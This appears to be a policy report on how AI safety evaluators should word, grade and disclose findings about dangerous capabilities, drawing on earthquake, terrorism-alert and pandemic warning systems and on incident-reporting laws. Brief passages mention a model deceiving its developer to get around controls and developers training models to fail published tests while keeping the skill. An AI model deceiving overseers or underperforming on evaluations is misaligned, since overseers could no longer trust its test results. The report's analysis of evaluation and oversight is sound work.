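Astronomers had almost eight years before the possible impact and could expect a clearer answer within weeks. Japanese seismologists had neither advantage on 8 August 2024, when a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off the southern island of Kyushu, at the edge of the Nankai Trough. This undersea fault zone has repeatedly produced earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. About two and a half hours later, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory that a huge earthquake there had become more likely than usual, while stressing that it was not predicting one.

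The chance of a huge earthquake in the following week was about one in several hundred, compared with roughly one in 1,000 in a normal week. The first figure came from a worldwide list of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, six of which (0.4%) had led to one of about magnitude 8 or above within seven days. The government asked people to check their emergency supplies and escape routes but otherwise carry on as normal.

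Many people and organisations did more than that. Shoppers emptied shelves of water and rice, holidaymakers cancelled hotel bookings at the busiest time of the summer, and some towns closed their beaches. Railways slowed trains, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called off a trip to Central Asia. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at the Nomura Research Institute, estimated that the advisory could cost about ¥196 billion (then about $1.3 billion) in lost travel spending. No huge earthquake had followed after a week, and the government ended its request for extra care as planned, while reminding people that one could still happen at any time.

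An evaluator should give the absolute probability of a risk as well as the increase. The risk in the advisory was both "several times more likely than usual" and "more than 99% likely not to happen this week". Someone who heard only about the increase had good reason to cancel a holiday, but might not have checked their supplies if they had heard only the absolute probability. The advisory also left a lot to local judgement, so neighbouring towns made different decisions. In 2025 the government revised its guidance to explain more concretely how businesses and local authorities could respond, but still left the decisions to them.

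### Surprising results from AI tests

AI evaluators have started to study how readers misunderstand their work. In 2025 METR published notes on how it had presented a trial in which experienced software developers were, surprisingly, slower when they could use AI tools. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. METR didn't believe that AI was useless for programming in general, but worried that readers would draw that conclusion.

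METR considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, because the evidence for this was stronger and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. It led instead with the finding that AI slowed developers down. METR reasoned that it had really measured the slowdown, and that playing down a result because it clashed with the organisation's own views would mislead people if those views were wrong. It then put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle of the main graph, because it expected many people to see only the graph.

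METR published an earlier paper about the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The paper explained in detail that it covered only software tasks that a computer could mark, but many readers thought it applied to all tasks. METR wished it had made the limits clearer in places such as the blog post. As a result, it now tries to write the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full report. In a warning, a caveat that could change what people do therefore belongs in the headline or the first sentence.

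Good wording can't make up for missing information. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. Under the checklist, developers would report the number of test questions and runs, the margin of error, the methods used to elicit the model's best performance and a human comparison. They would also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote this down before testing. STREAM covers only how clearly a company reports its tests, so a weak evaluation could score well if the company described it fully.

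The questions about ruling in and ruling out respond to a common criticism that the results in developers' reports often don't support the conclusions. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but had not crossed its threshold. o3 had matched or beaten human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported, and the company didn't say what score would have changed that conclusion. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the results of six multiple-choice tests in the same area, with no human scores for comparison. Either company may have been right, and developers can have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker. But readers who don't know which result would have counted as dangerous can't tell whether the test could have found a danger.

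### No evidence of danger, or evidence of no danger?

"We found no evidence that the model is dangerous" is true if the model failed an excellent test, but also if the test was poor or there was no test. "We found evidence that the model is not dangerous" is a much stronger claim because it requires a test that would probably have detected the danger.

Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model has a dangerous capability, and that the test never flags a harmless model. If the test detects 90% of dangerous models and this one passes, the chance falls to about 2%. If it detects only 30% of them, the chance falls to about 15%. With no test, it stays at 20%. The evaluator could announce "no evidence of danger" in all three cases, and most readers would be equally reassured each time. Such reassurance can do great harm, as it may have done before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila,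 Italy.

An evaluator that wants to reassure people should say how likely its test was to catch a dangerous capability. If it doesn't know, it can say so: "The model did not complete the task in 50 attempts, but we don't know how often our method would detect this ability in a model that had it."

### Wording the result of the 40-versus-40 trial

The fictional trial of 80 novices, in which 12 of 40 people succeeded with the model and 6 of 40 without it, is easy to word badly. An alarming version might be:

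> AI model doubles amateurs' ability to make biological weapons, safety testers warn.

This wording presents an uncertain estimate as a fact. It also replaces a harmless laboratory exercise with a weapon, which nobody in the trial tried to make. If a larger trial found a smaller effect, readers would reasonably feel that the evaluator had misled them.

A reassuring version might be:

> Safety trial finds no significant evidence that AI model helps amateurs with laboratory work.

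A statistician could defend every word of this sentence, which makes it more dangerous than the first version. The lack of a "significant" effect here means only that the 95% interval includes zero, but many readers will take "significant" to mean "important", and a headline writer may drop the word. The sentence also leaves out that twice as many people succeeded with the model as without it, and that the trial was too small to detect a worrying effect reliably.

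A better version would be:

> In a trial, 12 of 40 novices completed a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 6 of 40 without it. This is a rise of 15 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 33. We think it is likely (55–80%) that the model raises novices' success on this task by at least 10 points, but we have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one small trial. We did not test whether anyone could make a weapon, which would take other skills and materials. If the model did help someone make one, many people could die. We are repeating the trial with 120 people in each group and expect results in March. We will withdraw this warning if the new trial rules out a rise of 10 points or more, and strengthen it if the whole range of plausible effects is above zero. If neither happens, we will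 say that the question is still open. Until then, we advise the developer to keep its current limits on requests for laboratory help.

The counts come first because they are the most certain part and readers can check them. The full range follows, without a plus-or-minus sign. Likelihood, confidence and severity each have their own sentence, and "likely" has its percentages beside it. The statement also defines "help" as a rise of at least 10 points on this task. Budescu and colleagues advise this kind of precision because people can disagree about a vague event even when they agree about its probability.

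The 55–80% range is partly a judgement. If the evaluator had no prior view of the effect's size, the trial alone would give about a 70% chance of a rise of at least 10 points. An evaluator that put weight on the real trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit, might choose "roughly even chance" instead. The evaluator should explain its choice in the full report so that others can disagree with it.

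The thresholds for the next trial are realistic. With 120 people in each group and no difference between them, the range would extend about 9 points either way, just enough to rule out a rise of 10. If the true rise were 15 points, the range would typically run from about 5 to 25. Publishing the thresholds in advance makes it harder for the evaluator to reinterpret a disappointing result, or for a developer to claim later that the warning had failed.

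Many people will read only one sentence about the finding, so the evaluator should write that sentence too: "Twice as many novices completed a laboratory task with the model as without it, but the trial was too small to show whether the model caused the difference." This is less striking than either bad headline, and some journalists will still write their own headlines.

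## What warning levels should AI evaluators use?

A hospital's security manager may receive dozens of warnings a month, and it takes a paragraph to describe one finding carefully. Warning levels help the manager decide which warnings to read first. But people can learn to ignore a badly designed scale, as the American government found with its colour-coded terrorism alerts.

### The terrorism colour code

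In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the White House introduced a five-level scale of terrorism risk: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). In *Color Bind* (2007), the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen explained why it failed. The directive behind the scale defined risk as the probability of an attack and its gravity, but didn't explain what made a risk "high" or "severe". When the level was orange, nobody could tell whether a small attack was likely or a huge one was merely possible. A government plan from January 2001 had been clearer because it listed the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each level.

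The designers expected agencies and local officials to spend a year deciding what they would do at each colour, but most were too busy. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants still weren't sure what red required. In 2003 polls, 73% of people knew the current colour, but only 9% had changed their routine because of the alerts.

People also came to suspect political motives. In February 2003 the administration lowered the alert level from orange to yellow so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought the alerts might be political. President Bush's approval rating rose by about three points on average after the level went up. That doesn't prove anyone raised the level to win votes, but without published criteria the government had little evidence to offer doubters.

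### How many levels?

Extra levels let an evaluator report small changes, but they are useful only if evaluators can use the evidence to tell them apart and somebody would respond differently to each. The government never used the colour code's green or blue levels nationally, and it used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. A task force that reviewed the code in 2009 split evenly on whether to keep a graded scale. If the government kept one, the task force wanted three levels, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009).

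The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in 2011 and replaced the colours with two alerts, "Elevated" and "Imminent", which both required a credible threat. According to DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System*, the department had issued neither alert when it decided to add a lower tier, the "Bulletin", for more general warnings. If a scale has no low level, an agency can't use it to warn people when the evidence is weak, as it usually is for AI evaluators.

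The World Health Organization (WHO) had a similar problem with a yes-or-no scale. Under its 2005 regulations, its director-general either declared an international health emergency or didn't. In January 2020, the committee advising him on the new coronavirus asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. He declared an emergency a week later, but many governments did little until March, when he called the outbreak a "pandemic", a term the regulations did not define. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 (see Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*) added a "pandemic emergency" for diseases that threaten to spread widely and overwhelm health systems. Think Global Health describes the aim as raising the alarm above the existing emergency. This may speed up the response to a known catastrophe, but it doesn't provide the level below an emergency that the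 committee had asked WHO to consider.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7, and each step is roughly ten times as severe as the one before. Experts can make such fine distinctions because they rate events that have already happened, when they can measure the radiation released and inspect the damage. Even then, Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, in March 2011, and took another month to reach 7. It had ordered everyone within 20 km to leave long before that. An AI evaluator grading a danger in advance could not reliably tell eight levels apart.

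### Should a level tell people what to do?

Some countries attach instructions to their terrorism alert levels. When Shapiro and Cohen wrote, each level of France's Vigipirate plan required specific measures, such as extra checks at government buildings. Instructions prevent mixed messages like the one Americans received one holiday season, when the government raised the alert level but told people to travel as usual.

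But the American government couldn't order states and companies to act, and AI evaluators usually can't either. Evaluators also know little about how a particular hospital or laboratory works. If raising the warning level automatically triggered a costly response, they might hesitate to raise it, as volcano observatories sometimes have.

Shapiro and Cohen proposed that the government negotiate the measures for each level in advance with the people who would carry them out. AI evaluators could do much the same. The level would describe the evidence, and each recipient would decide beforehand what to do when the level changed. A bank might install security updates faster at one level and disconnect its older systems at the next.

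### Fixed triggers or expert judgement?

Fixed triggers make it harder to delay an unwelcome warning. WHO's regulations, for example, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Publishing the trigger also lets outsiders check the decision. In *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, the first rule that matches a danger determines how closely to monitor it. The evaluator reports which rule applied so that others can challenge it.

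Judgement is useful because nobody can list every danger in advance. A model might show an alarming ability that no test was designed to detect. Experts can also recognise when a result that crosses a trigger comes from a broken test. However, judgement is easier to apply inconsistently than a fixed trigger. In 2003 DHS decided internally to raise its colour-coded alert level only on detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. In July 2005, after bombings in London, it raised the level for public transport while saying it had no specific, credible information about such an attack. It lowered the level a month later, citing the lack of specific threats.

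A reasonable compromise is to let triggers set a minimum warning level and let experts choose a higher one if they publish their reasons. The triggers should also be fairly sensitive. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a government-led effort to build very powerful AI, argues that the threshold for reporting a capability should be lower than the threshold for unacceptable risk.

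### One scale or one for each audience?

The 2009 task force found that the colour code worked fairly well for police and other emergency services, who were in regular contact with the department, but poorly for the public. That suggests giving each audience its own scale. Volcanologists use one scale for aircraft and another for people on the ground.

Separate scales also cause confusion, especially if they share labels. In February 2005 New York's state security website listed the state at yellow and New York City at orange. The colours looked like the federal ones, but the yellow was a local alert with no published explanation. A shared scale works only if everyone accepts it. The United States formally rejected the WHO amendments, according to South Centre (2025), so the new top tier does not bind the country.

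Targeted advice does more good than an extra scale. Shapiro and Cohen showed why with a simple formula. If an alert covers N equally likely targets, the chance that any one of them will be hit is

P(attack, given the alert) ÷ N.

Suppose an alert implies a 10% chance of an attack on one of 1,000 buildings. Each building then faces a 1 in 10,000 chance, and few owners will pay for guards, whereas the same alert for only ten buildings implies a 1 in 100 chance for each. A warning about AI-assisted intrusions could likewise name the kind of software at risk. But anyone left out may relax, and attackers can switch targets. An evaluator should therefore use one scale for the finding and write separate advice for each group, including those who seem less exposed.

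### How should a warning end?

The colour code had no reliable way to lower the alert level. One adviser said in 2009 that big cities such as New York seemed to have been at orange since the 2001 attacks, which made the colour less meaningful. The task force proposed that anyone who wanted to keep the level raised should have to justify doing so, and that after each alert officials should explain what had happened.

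The replacement system gave every alert an expiry date. The government can extend an alert or cancel it early, but must announce the change in the same way as the original, according to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*. The June 2025 bulletin about possible Iranian retaliation had its expiry date, 22 September, near the top (DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025)).

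Automatic expiry stops old warnings from accumulating, but it makes the absence of a warning hard to interpret. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, no public bulletin was in force. The alert website carried a notice that it had not been updated since 17 February because of a funding lapse, according to HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026). Salon's *DHS funding lapse fuels fear of domestic attacks* (2026) reported that there was still no current advisory in the third week of the war. Jao, Hesson and Bose (2026) reported that the White House had also held back a separate bulletin for state and local police, saying it needed to check the bulletin's accuracy. A similar document was issued on 20 March, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The public couldn't tell whether the lack of a current bulletin meant that officials saw no threat, were still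 checking one, or had stopped updating the site.

A review date is safer for a warning than an expiry date. On the review date, the evaluator has to renew, change or withdraw the warning and give reasons. If it misses the date, the public register should show the review as overdue and leave the warning in place.

### Risk tiers for AI models

Researchers have proposed several scales for grading AI dangers, but not all of them measure the same thing. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) presents a plan from an expert meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The plan is to sort models by expected harm, which combines the likelihood of each harm with its severity, and to decide in advance which safeguards each tier needs. The paper's example has four tiers: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable.

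In one illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm is acceptable but a 95% chance is not, and a 1% chance of a serious harm is acceptable but a 5% chance is not. A single limit on expected harm can produce these results only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one, so the figures imply a value judgement. Tiers make such judgements explicit. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public should make them, because companies under competitive pressure might cut corners.

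The probabilities are much harder to estimate. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a standard that engineers can check against long experience with aircraft parts. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions. They advised companies to use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on those thresholds.

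Caputo and colleagues accept that some harms can't yet be quantified and suggest using scenarios for those. They also propose a safety buffer for measurement error, which would put borderline models in the higher tier. This is sensible for precise tests but awkward for small ones. The trial of 80 novices had a margin of error of 18 points. If the threshold were a 10-point rise in success, a buffer that wide would put a model in the higher tier even if its users did 7 points worse than people without it.

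### Sorting AI incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sorts events that have already occurred into three levels: "escalate" if they need international coordination, "alert" if they call for sharing information or offering support, and "discard" if they need no international response. Assessors work through eight criteria in order. They check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is within scope, then look for three conditions that justify escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model, and a developer's loss of control. The remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

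The three early conditions matter because a developer may see a model give dangerous help but never learn what the user did next. California's SB 53 counts the theft of a model as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, according to Gomez and colleagues, and by then it may be too late to act.

The team tried the framework on ten documented incidents. They classified five as "escalate", including a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and a wave of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok. They classified two as "alert", including an exposed database that held 1.5 million access tokens, and discarded the other three.

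The test was useful for finding gaps, but it can't show how accurate the framework is, because the designers chose and graded the incidents themselves and had no independent answer to compare with theirs. Ten notable cases also can't show how often the framework would raise an alarm over something trivial. The team applied the rules flexibly in two of the escalations. The rules call for severity of at least 4 out of 5, but the deepfakes and a set of psychological harms to chatbot users scored no higher than 3 in any category. The team escalated them after considering many small harms together.

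One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Discarding it treats a case where AI may have helped as one where it didn't. *R-BED* handles this better by labelling a danger that nobody has monitored "Unresolved" and never counting the missing data as evidence of safety.

Gomez and colleagues also point out that some harms never stop. If a small share of chatbot users is always in distress, a trigger based on any harm would stay on permanently, much like the colour code's yellow. They suggest watching for an unusual rise in the rate instead. This needs a reliable baseline, and only developers have the data to build one. Even developers would miss some patterns. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, note that some state influence campaigns left no trace in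 any developer's systems.

A warning level should show how strong the evidence is that a model has a dangerous capability. In the two proposals, a risk tier instead estimates how much harm to expect from a model, given its users and safeguards, and an incident scale measures how bad an event was or could have become. Evaluators are usually better placed to judge evidence of a capability than to estimate harm, because they don't control the safeguards and rarely know what attackers intend.

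### An illustrative four-level scheme

The scheme below is an illustration created for this report, and no evaluator uses it. Before testing, the evaluator publishes a threshold, the result at which the capability would be dangerous. The warning level depends on how the actual result compares with that threshold.

| Level | Evidence required | Standard wording | Who is notified | Review | Stand-down |
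|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not found | The 95% range lies wholly below the threshold. | "Our test would probably have found a dangerous level of this ability, and it did not." | Developer; public, in the test report | After 6 months or a change to the model | Already the lowest level |
| 2. Indicated | The best estimate reaches the threshold, but the range includes no effect. | "One test suggests that the model has this ability, but chance could explain the result." | Developer and government testing institute | Within 90 days | A stronger test meets the Level 1 standard. |
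| 3. Supported | The best estimate reaches the threshold, and the range excludes no effect. | "The model has some of this ability. We do not yet know whether it has enough to be dangerous." | Also organisations that can reduce the danger | Every 30 days | A stronger test meets the standard for a lower level. |
| 4. Established | The whole range lies above the threshold, and a second team gets the same result. | "The model has a dangerous level of this ability, and a second team has confirmed it." | Also regulators and ministers | Every 30 days | New tests overturn the result, or checks show that defences work. |

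A model has no level and is listed as "Unresolved" if it has no adequate test or if its first result is too imprecise to meet any of the four standards. It returns to Unresolved if the evaluator discovers a flaw that invalidates its only test. Evaluators should report some events, such as the theft of a model, immediately rather than waiting to assign a level.

The level grades confidence in the evidence, and a separate label gives the possible harm. "Limited" means damage that people could repair within weeks, "severe" means some deaths or a long failure of an essential service, and "catastrophic" means mass deaths. The colour code and the Torino scale have no separate label for harm. Under this system, "Level 4, possible harm limited" could describe a proven ability to write spam, while "Level 2, possible harm catastrophic" could describe weak evidence that a model could help with a biological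 weapon. The notice also gives the evaluator's probability as a number.

When a finding suggests that the possible harm is catastrophic, the evaluator notifies everyone listed for the next warning level up, because easy precautions are then worth taking on weaker evidence.

Experts can raise a warning one level above the level its trigger sets if they publish their reasons. The warning drops back at the next review unless they justify the higher level again. If the evaluator closes a Level 4 warning because defences have improved, the record still shows the capability as established, so that nobody thinks the original warning was a mistake.

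### Placing the 40-versus-40 trial

In the fictional trial, 12 successes against 6 give a best estimate of a 15-percentage-point increase. That is above the 10-point threshold, but the range of −3 to +33 includes zero, so there may be no effect. The finding therefore belongs at Level 2, with the possible harm rated catastrophic.

A model that gave no help would reach Level 2 in about one in seven trials of this size. That false alarm rate is acceptable for a level that leads mainly to further testing and temporary limits on requests for laboratory help, but it would be too high for one that stopped a release for a year.

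The planned replication has 120 people in each group. If 18 people in the group without the model succeed, the result could change the warning level as follows.

| Successes with the model | Difference in points (95% range) | New level |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 120 | 0 (−9 to +9) | 1 |
| 24 of 120 | +5 (−5 to +15) | Stays at 2 |
| 36 of 120 | +15 (+5 to +25) | 3 |
| 45 of 120 | +22.5 (+12 to +33) | 3, or 4 if a second team confirms it |

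The evaluator should judge the replication by itself. The original trial led to a warning because its result was high, and results selected for being high tend to overstate the effect. Pooling that trial with the first row would give totals of 30 of 160 and 24 of 160, and the range of about −4 to +12 would keep the warning at Level 2. The evaluator should announce the rule against pooling before the replication starts, or the rule will look like an excuse for whichever answer the evaluator prefers.

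An evaluator needs a large trial to lower a warning reliably. Even if the model made no difference, a trial with 120 people in each group would bring the warning down to Level 1 only about six times in ten. Raising that to nine in ten would take roughly 270 people in each group. A developer that wanted a warning lifted would therefore have a good reason to help pay for a larger trial, though somebody else would have to run it.

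### Could people game the triggers?

A developer could avoid a warning without making its model safer. It might train the model to fail the published laboratory task while leaving related skills intact, or offer it for testing just before an upgrade. Koessler and colleagues make a similar objection to limits on estimated risk, which reward companies for producing low estimates. Evaluators could also distort the results. One that wants publicity could keep testing until a model crosses a trigger, and one that fears losing access could avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the developer.

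The scheme can discourage companies from running tiny trials to avoid Level 3. The ranges from such trials nearly always include no effect, which keeps a model out of Level 3, but they are also too wide to qualify it for Level 1. With 40 people in each group and six successes in both, the range would be −16 to +16 points, so a model tested for the first time would stay Unresolved. This deterrent works only if customers and regulators treat "Unresolved" as a reason for caution.

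Evaluators should also register every trial before it begins and publish all the results, because selective reporting can produce false warnings. An evaluator that ran five trials like the 40-versus-40 one on harmless models, and published only the most alarming, would have about an even chance of announcing a Level 2 finding. Evaluators can keep some tasks secret and audit some models at random, as *R-BED* recommends for monitoring. None of these rules helps if a developer refuses to hand over its most capable model.

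### Do levels hide disagreement?

On 23 January 2020, WHO's advisers split about evenly on whether the coronavirus was an international emergency. The official status was "no emergency." WHO disclosed the split, but a government that looked only at the status would have missed it.

The four-level scheme could also hide disagreement. Two experts might agree that the 40-versus-40 result meets the standard for Level 2 but disagree about whether the laboratory task resembles making a weapon. If one puts the chance that the model gives dangerous help at 38% and the other at 2%, their average is 20%, the same as if both had said 20%. Experts who agree on 20% probably need a larger trial, while these two need a more realistic task.

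The notice should therefore give the lowest and highest individual estimates and the main reason they differ. Critics will quote the lowest estimate and campaigners the highest, and some readers may decide that the experts know nothing. Experiments with official statistics suggest that giving a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, but those ranges were much narrower than 2% to 38%. Evaluators could test such a notice on hospital managers and officials before they need to send a real one.

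## Who should be told first, and what should be published?

After wording a finding and giving it a level, an evaluator must decide whom to tell first and when to tell the public. Publication lets people protect themselves and lets outsiders check whether the evaluator is right. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that outside scrutiny helped after the break-in at Hugging Face. Academics, online sceptics and employees of rival companies used the few public facts to identify what OpenAI still had to explain.

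A warning can be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. The hazard depends on how much the warning reveals. An attacker learns almost nothing from "AI models are getting better at finding software flaws". An attacker who learns which model is best knows where to start, and the prompts and tools that brought out the ability could save them weeks of work. An early announcement can also cause needless alarm if a larger trial later fails to find the ability.

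### Deadlines in software security

Security researchers face the same conflict when they find a flaw in a widely used program. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before anyone repairs it, but if they tell only the program's maker, it may do nothing. Many therefore use coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can reduce a danger before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. The researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the company a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes the details. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

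Without a deadline, a company has little reason to fix a flaw quickly, because its customers don't know about it. Delay is risky because an attacker may find the flaw independently. If the chance of that is 2% each week, it is about 8% over four weeks and 23% over 13.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to fix than software flaws. A lasting fix may require changes to a hospital's computers or to the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their customers' orders, so an evaluator may need to tell many more people.

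### The 2024 proposal for AI capabilities

In June 2024, researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a similar system for the United States, called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. They used "dual-use" to mean abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, some of which could also help defenders.

The process begins with a "finder", who could be a developer, a contracted evaluator, a government tester or an unaffiliated researcher. The finder reports the evidence to the developer and to a central coordinator, preferably inside the government. The report identifies the model, lists the dangerous-capability tests and their results, and describes the developer's safeguards. It leaves out the model's design and training methods, which a rival or a hostile state might want to steal.

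The coordinator would sort the reports by urgency and send the serious ones to a working group for that type of danger. The researchers suggested that the health department lead on biological weapons and the federal cybersecurity agency on cyberattacks. The coordinator would handle models that act autonomously, because no existing agency clearly had that job. Reports of a threat that could kill hundreds of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

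The working group then checks the finding and brings in "defenders", those who can reduce the danger, such as other agencies, AI companies, or firms that make DNA to order. The researchers expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year and estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million annually.

They wanted Congress to require developers of the most advanced models to report, with penalties for those that failed to. Independent researchers could report voluntarily. If Congress did not act, developers could also report voluntarily, under agreements that limited what the government could do with the information.

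The proposal was meant to give defenders as much time as possible before a capability became public, but it set no deadline for publication. That is a serious omission, because a deadline stops private reports about software from staying private indefinitely.

Congress has not created the proposed coordinator. A 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The closest thing in practice is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to defenders it chose itself.

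### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

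Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm. Two involve death or injury, either because someone stole or altered a model or because a developer lost control of one. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes true, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

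A worrying test result is not an incident under these definitions, so a developer would not have to file an incident report even if an evaluator found strong evidence that its model helps novices make weapons. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies need not tell the emergency office even about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state summaries about internal use, but normally only every three months, which is a long wait if the danger is severe.

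The Hugging Face break-in showed how narrow the law is. Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had already doubted that it would, mainly because it would be hard to prove that an incident with no injuries and little financial damage raised catastrophic risk. They also noticed that the requirement is circular, because a developer has to report only if it already knows things that an investigation would normally have to establish. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same gap.

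Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The public receives very little, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. Even the versions sent to legislators may omit information that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027, the emergency office must also produce an anonymised summary each year.

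Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must report serious incidents to the European Commission and national authorities. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists these incidents as deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and major security breaches such as the theft of a model. Developers have two days to report disrupted infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They add that a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

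The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable in Europe but that future incidents may not be. Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time they release the model, and the EU's scientific panel can send a qualified alert. But these rules don't set a timetable for warning the hospitals or laboratories that could protect themselves.

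### Notice within 24 hours

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a much broader trigger. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose certain dangers. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model to find the cause, and order developers to improve their safeguards.

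Ortega borrows this approach from industries that report near misses. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator in Connecticut told the regulator that a containment system had been out of action for eight hours, even though nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

| Scheme | What triggers a report | First deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Severe harm, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State emergency office, or police or another authority in urgent cases |
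| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm or a major security breach | 2 to 15 days | European Commission and national authorities |
| 2024 proposal | Evidence of a dangerous capability | Not specified | Developer and government coordinator |
| Ortega's proposal | Anything that weakens a safety claim | 24 hours | Government agency |

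Suppose a developer had claimed that its model gives novices no meaningful help in the laboratory. The result of the 40-versus-40 trial would weaken that claim, so under Ortega's rule the developer would have one day to report it, even though chance could explain the result. That seems reasonable, because a private notice to one agency does little harm and the agency can respond by asking for a larger trial. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest saving time by sending a brief notice first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the problem.

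Ortega's scheme has gaps. It covers only publicly released models, so it might have missed the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It also leaves open how the rules would apply to downloadable models. Developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, since any claim might later oblige them to file a report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review the claims before release.

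### Three cases

The 2024 proposal argues that, until defences are ready, a private warning can work only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. When neither is true, secrecy mainly keeps defenders uninformed. Checking these two conditions helps an evaluator decide how long to wait before publishing. No law sets the time limits suggested below, which adapt the deadlines used for software flaws and incident reports.

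| | Developer can limit the capability before release | Anyone can download the model | Developer disputes the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Developer, then government testing institute | Government testing institute | Developer and government testing institute |
| Next | Makers of the affected software, within a week | Other defenders and the developer, within 3 days | Developer replies within 14 days; a second team reviews the evidence |
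| Public | On release or after 90 days, whichever is earlier | After 30 days, or 7 in urgent cases | After 90 days, even if the dispute continues |

If an attack is already under way, evaluators should tell the victim first. According to KQED, Hugging Face had to discover and stop the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to OpenAI's own testing.

Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can break into a program that many hospitals use. The developer should hear first because it can restrict which staff use the model, protect it better against theft and delay the release. The government institute should get a copy of the report the same day so that the developer can't quietly ignore it. The program's makers need to know within a week so that they can start fixing it, and hospitals should hear as soon as they can do something useful.

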